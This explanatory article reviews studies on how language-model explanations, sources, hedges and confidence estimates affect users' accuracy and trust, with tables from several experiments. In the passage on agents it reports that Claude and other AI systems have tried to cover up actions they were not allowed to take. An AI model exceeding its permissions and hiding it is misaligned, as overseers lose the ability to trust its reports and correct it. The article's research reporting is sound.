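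The 308 participants, all adults in the United States, each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Participants saw responses from a fictional LLM called Theta and were not told that it was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. Theta gave an answer alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, including those for the wrong answers, and the sources came from the AI search engine Perplexity.

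The first two columns of figures in the table show the participants' accuracy in the experiment. The last three, calculated from these rates, show what their overall accuracy would be with models that were right 50%, 75% or 90% of the time.

| What participants saw | Theta right | Theta wrong | Model right 50% of the time | Model right 75% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
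| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 55.9% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 63.0% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 63.0% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 65.7% | 74.2% |

Explanations led people to follow Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Participants' accuracy rose from 67.2% to 78.2% when Theta was right and fell from 21.8% to 17.2% when it was wrong. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each response justified its answer. For responses with explanations, the ratings were nearly the same when the answer was right (5.52) and when it was wrong (5.51). Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong, 65.3% wanted to ask one after an answer alone, but only 27.6% did after an answer with an explanation.

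Sources by themselves improved participants' accuracy, to 73.4% when Theta was right and 31.8% when it was wrong, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong and offered sources, participants who clicked got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Part of this difference may come from more careful people choosing to click. Most of those who clicked still gave the wrong answer, although the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate. They also spent about twice as long on the question as those who didn't click.

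Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that products could highlight contradictions. But they didn't assign the contradictions at random, and the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. A model that contradicts itself less often would also give readers fewer of these signs that an answer may be wrong.

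### When would explanations beat sources?

The best format depends on how often a model is right, and Theta was wrong far more often than most people would tolerate in a product. Compared with sources alone, explanations alone raised participants' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when Theta was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when Theta was wrong. With those effects, explanations alone would beat sources alone only if the model were right more than about 75% of the time, because the gain and loss cancel out when 4.8*p* = 14.6(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of questions the model gets right.

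Showing both explanations and sources did better than showing explanations alone, whether Theta was right or wrong. It would also do better than showing sources alone for any model that was right more than about 57% of the time.

These thresholds are rough. If the true gain from explanations on right answers were 2.8 points instead of 4.8, the 75% threshold would become 84%. The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate model, which is doubtful. If the measured rates held with a model that was right 75% of the time, people would be right only 63% of the time under either format, so they would do better by copying every answer. People who noticed that a model was usually right would probably follow it more, and the effects of explanations and sources might then change.

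The calculation also assumes that the questions would be as hard and the sources as good as in the experiment. Kim and colleagues picked questions on which the wrong answer seemed more plausible to most people, and easier questions might give quite different results. Finally, the calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If following bad medical advice is worse than ignoring good advice, a model would have to be right more than 75% of the time for explanations alone to be the better choice.

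### What should a product explain?

For some products, the most useful explanation contains little about the model itself. Liao and Wortman Vaughan regard links to the web pages behind a search engine's answer as a form of explanation. In the mayor's case, a link could show whether the false claim of a conviction came from a web page. But links can be unfaithful too. The roadmap cites research showing that AI search engines often made unsupported statements and gave inaccurate citations. A link to a page that never mentions a conviction would not help the mayor find the source of the error.

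By contrast, programmers who used an LLM to write code mainly wanted explanations so that they could write better prompts, according to a study by Liao, Vaughan and colleagues. An account of why the model produced a particular line of code would be of limited use for that. Programmers would benefit more from knowing what kinds of request the tool can handle and how to change a request to get a better result. They can check such advice immediately by changing the prompt and running it again, so its faithfulness matters much less.

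When an LLM acts as an agent, carrying out tasks through other software, people need to know what it did. After an unwanted purchase, for example, a log of the agent's searches and the prices it found would be more dependable than the LLM's own explanation, because ordinary software can record each step as it happens. The log may be all a customer needs to get a refund.

But the log wouldn't show why the LLM chose that product, and the LLM's own account may be least reliable in the cases that matter most. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time. An investigator would need to compare the log and the written reasoning with evidence from inside the model.

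## How can a language model tell people that it may be wrong?

Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine needs some idea of how likely the answer is to be wrong, even though they may not care how the chatbot reached it. Liao and Vaughan say that developers have to choose which kind of uncertainty to measure, and then how to express it. An estimate is of little use if nobody notices it, and a poor one can mislead people even if it is clearly expressed.

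### Probable words and correct answers

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. This generation probability measures how likely the model is to produce a particular wording. Many wordings can express the same fact, so it is not a direct measure of the model's confidence in that fact.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, show that a model can seem less certain than it is when different wordings of the same answer are counted separately. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France has a 0.5 probability of producing "Paris", 0.4 of "It's Paris" and 0.1 of "London". A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is zero when one answer is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more answers. Counting the three answers separately gives an entropy of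 about 0.94 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, so adding their probabilities gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, and the entropy drops to about 0.33.

If the second answer were "Rome" instead of "It's Paris", the entropy of the wordings would still be 0.94, and grouping the answers by meaning wouldn't reduce it. The entropy of the wordings therefore doesn't show whether a model is varying its phrasing or giving two different cities.

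Kuhn and colleagues have the model answer the same question several times, often fewer than 20. A smaller language model then checks whether two answers imply each other, and answers that do go into the same group. On two sets of questions, the entropy of the groups was better than the other measures they tried at predicting whether the model was right.

But this method only detects inconsistency. A model that always named Sydney as the capital of Australia would be wrong every time and still have an entropy of zero. Liao and Vaughan add that it can be unclear what counts as correct. A summary of a discharge note might be accurate except for one wrong dose, and a single number for the whole summary would not show the error.

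### Matching confidence to accuracy

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The Brier score is one way to measure this. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At 80% confidence, (*p* − *y*)² is 0.04 for a right answer and 0.64 for a wrong one. A model that always states 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If it were right only half the time, it would score 0.34, and stating 50% instead would lower its score to 0.25.

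Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. A model that picks at random among four options and always reports 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.1875. To do better, a model has to answer some questions more accurately than it would by guessing, and report higher confidence in those answers.

Companies often withhold generation probabilities, so outside researchers usually ask models to state their confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were practically unanswerable, such as one about the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103 (lower is better). Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and admitting it. The worst,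 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues also tested one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. The volunteer answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but had almost the same Brier score, 0.105. A good sense of which answers were doubtful made up for knowing less.

Models' confidence also depends on how hard the questions are. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that 11 somewhat older models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on hard questions and mostly underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they were told a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. They then guessed the age at which the person would die and stated the chance that the guess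 was close. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance, based on official life tables, was 9.6%.

This pattern is bad for users because the models were most overconfident where people most needed a warning. But the types of model differed markedly. Across the whole life-expectancy test, the five that their developers market as reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence and a 54.2% chance of being right. The other six averaged 66.5% confidence and a 52.8% chance of being right. Neither study included the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

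Models may also contain better information about their accuracy than they state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the internal signal for stated confidence. The researchers reduced calibration error by reading the first signal and steering the stated number toward it. There is therefore the same reason to doubt a model's stated confidence as its explanation of an answer, since both are text the model has learned to produce. Stated confidence can be especially uninformative in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that are trained to follow instructions state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

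### What a programmer wants to know

Even a perfectly calibrated number may measure the wrong thing. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which Liao and Vaughan worked on, tested this with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each programmer did three short tasks, starting from flawed code that OpenAI's Codex model had written. For one task, they saw only the code. For another, the tool highlighted the tokens with the lowest generation probability, and for the remaining task, it highlighted the tokens a programmer was most likely to change.

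Generation probability was a poor guide to errors. When a programmer names a new variable, for example, many names are acceptable, so each has a low probability even though none is a mistake. In a task about converting numbers to base 7, the low-probability highlights marked correct words such as "class" and "return". The other method highlighted only a stray zero, which was the main error.

| | No highlights | Low generation probability | Likely to be edited |
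|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, capped at 10 minutes | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Automatic tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |

Programmers were significantly faster with the likely-edit highlights than with the low-probability ones. The speed advantage of likely-edit highlights over no highlights was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

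Vasconcelos and colleagues based the likely-edit highlights on changes that other programmers had made to the same code. A commercial tool wouldn't have that advantage, because it would have to predict changes to code that nobody had seen before. Such predictions can also miss mistakes that programmers miss. In the base-7 task, deleting the stray zero was enough to pass the tests, but the program still failed in one case that the tests didn't cover.

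The experiment still supports choosing a measure to suit the user's task. Predicting which words a user would edit can help a programmer see where to look when fixing code, but it would be useless to someone who wants to know whether an answer about a medicine is true.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Once developers have an estimate, the simplest way to express it is in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how people respond to such hedges. Their 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources, including the internet. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, four of them right and four wrong. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, with small changes.

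One group saw AI answers without hedges. For two other groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in impersonal language ("It's not clear, but..."). The last group had no AI answers. The percentages in the table are estimates from statistical models that account for differences between people and questions.

| | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
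|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

Compared with AI answers without hedges, first-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges moved both in the same directions, but the differences weren't statistically significant. People without the AI were the most accurate, probably because the AI was wrong half the time and 92.9% of them searched the internet, compared with 19.1% of those who saw AI answers without hedges.

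Within the group that saw impersonal hedges, participants agreed with 70.9% of hedged answers and 84.7% of unhedged ones, a significant difference. Within the first-person group, the rates were 73.4% and 79.5%, which was not a significant difference. First-person hedges may therefore have worked partly by making people more careful about every answer. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. Kim and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

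The hedges contained no information about whether an answer was right, so the experiment tests the effect of making people more cautious rather than the effect of calibrated hedging. Caution helps when half the answers are wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects held elsewhere, random hedges would lower people's overall accuracy with any system that was right more than about 74% of the time.

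Calibrated hedges could prevent more mistakes than they cause. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Assuming the same effects, hedging on a random half of the answers would prevent about 0.4 mistakes and cause about 1.4. Hedging on ten answers, five of them wrong, would prevent the same 0.4 mistakes and cause 0.15.

### Do hedges put people off?

Developers may worry that frequent expressions of doubt will drive people away from a chatbot's useful answers. Kim and colleagues found some support for this, since willingness to use the system fell from 3.25 to 2.91 when it hedged in the first person. One participant said it was "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could trust ..." But people should be reluctant to use a system that is wrong half the time, so the drop may have been appropriate.

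First-person hedges also didn't lead people to reject many correct answers. When the AI was right, people gave the correct answer 89.2% of the time with a hedge and 92.2% without one. Impersonal hedges didn't reduce people's willingness to use the system, but they lowered people's accuracy more when the AI was right, from 94.8% to 83.1%. The experiment can't show whether people would abandon a reliable system that hedged, because the system was unreliable and each person used it only once.

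A product could avoid the problem by leaving out doubtful claims. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 people AI answers in which some details were wrong. People trusted the AI more when the researchers removed those details or made them vaguer (changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s", for example) than when the researchers highlighted them.

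But human reviewers had already identified the false details. A product would have to rely on its own estimates, so it would sometimes hide true information and leave errors in place. Readers would then have less to check and might trust the remaining errors more.

### When the estimates come from a real model

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct evidence on hedges that carry information. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. When people read the models' default explanations, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would rate the right one as more likely to be correct about 59% to 60% of the time, where 50% would be chance. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. For the multiple-choice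 questions, this confidence was the probability of the model generating the letter A, B, C or D. This measure works much better here than in ordinary text because each answer has only one wording.

Steyvers and colleagues then showed people answers worded with low, medium or high confidence, and afterward selected the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people could better judge how reliable the model was, but they answered the multiple-choice questions no more accurately. Most had no expertise in the subjects, and when they rejected the model's answer, they usually chose another wrong one. People in the medical experiment, by contrast, could look for the answer elsewhere, so a warning may help people make better decisions only if they can act on it.

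Giving people a way to check a model's answers may not be enough. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions, along with links and a search tool. Some of them also saw real uncertainty estimates from a small OpenAI model. One group saw a single score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and a third saw individual words shaded according to their generation probability.

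None of these displays made people more accurate. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, although half the answers were wrong and a warning should have lowered agreement. People who saw the diagram clicked on links for an estimated 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those who saw no uncertainty estimates. They may have felt that the diagram made it unnecessary to check the answers themselves. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that overconfident estimates and very hard questions could explain why accuracy did not improve.

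People may also respond only weakly to a system's confidence. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it was less certain. Explaining the AI's uncertainty made no difference to these ratings.

### What products show

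Most people don't get even an imperfect estimate. UC Irvine (2025) noted in its summary of the Steyvers study that chatbots such as ChatGPT didn't automatically indicate how confident they were in an answer. Yet Smith and colleagues found in their survey that many people want confidence indicators. Instead, as Michael and colleagues point out, ChatGPT has a standing notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Other chatbots have similar notices. The notice is true, but it is the same for every answer, so it can't help anyone decide which answers to check.

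Good estimates matter more when an LLM acts as an agent. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that the usual calibration measures miss failures that occur when a model must repeatedly decide whether to act, look for more evidence or ask for help. A shopping agent, for example, needs to express any doubt before it buys a product. Its developer could make it check with the customer whenever its confidence in a purchase is below 90%, but an overconfident model would often fail to ask when it was about to buy the wrong product.
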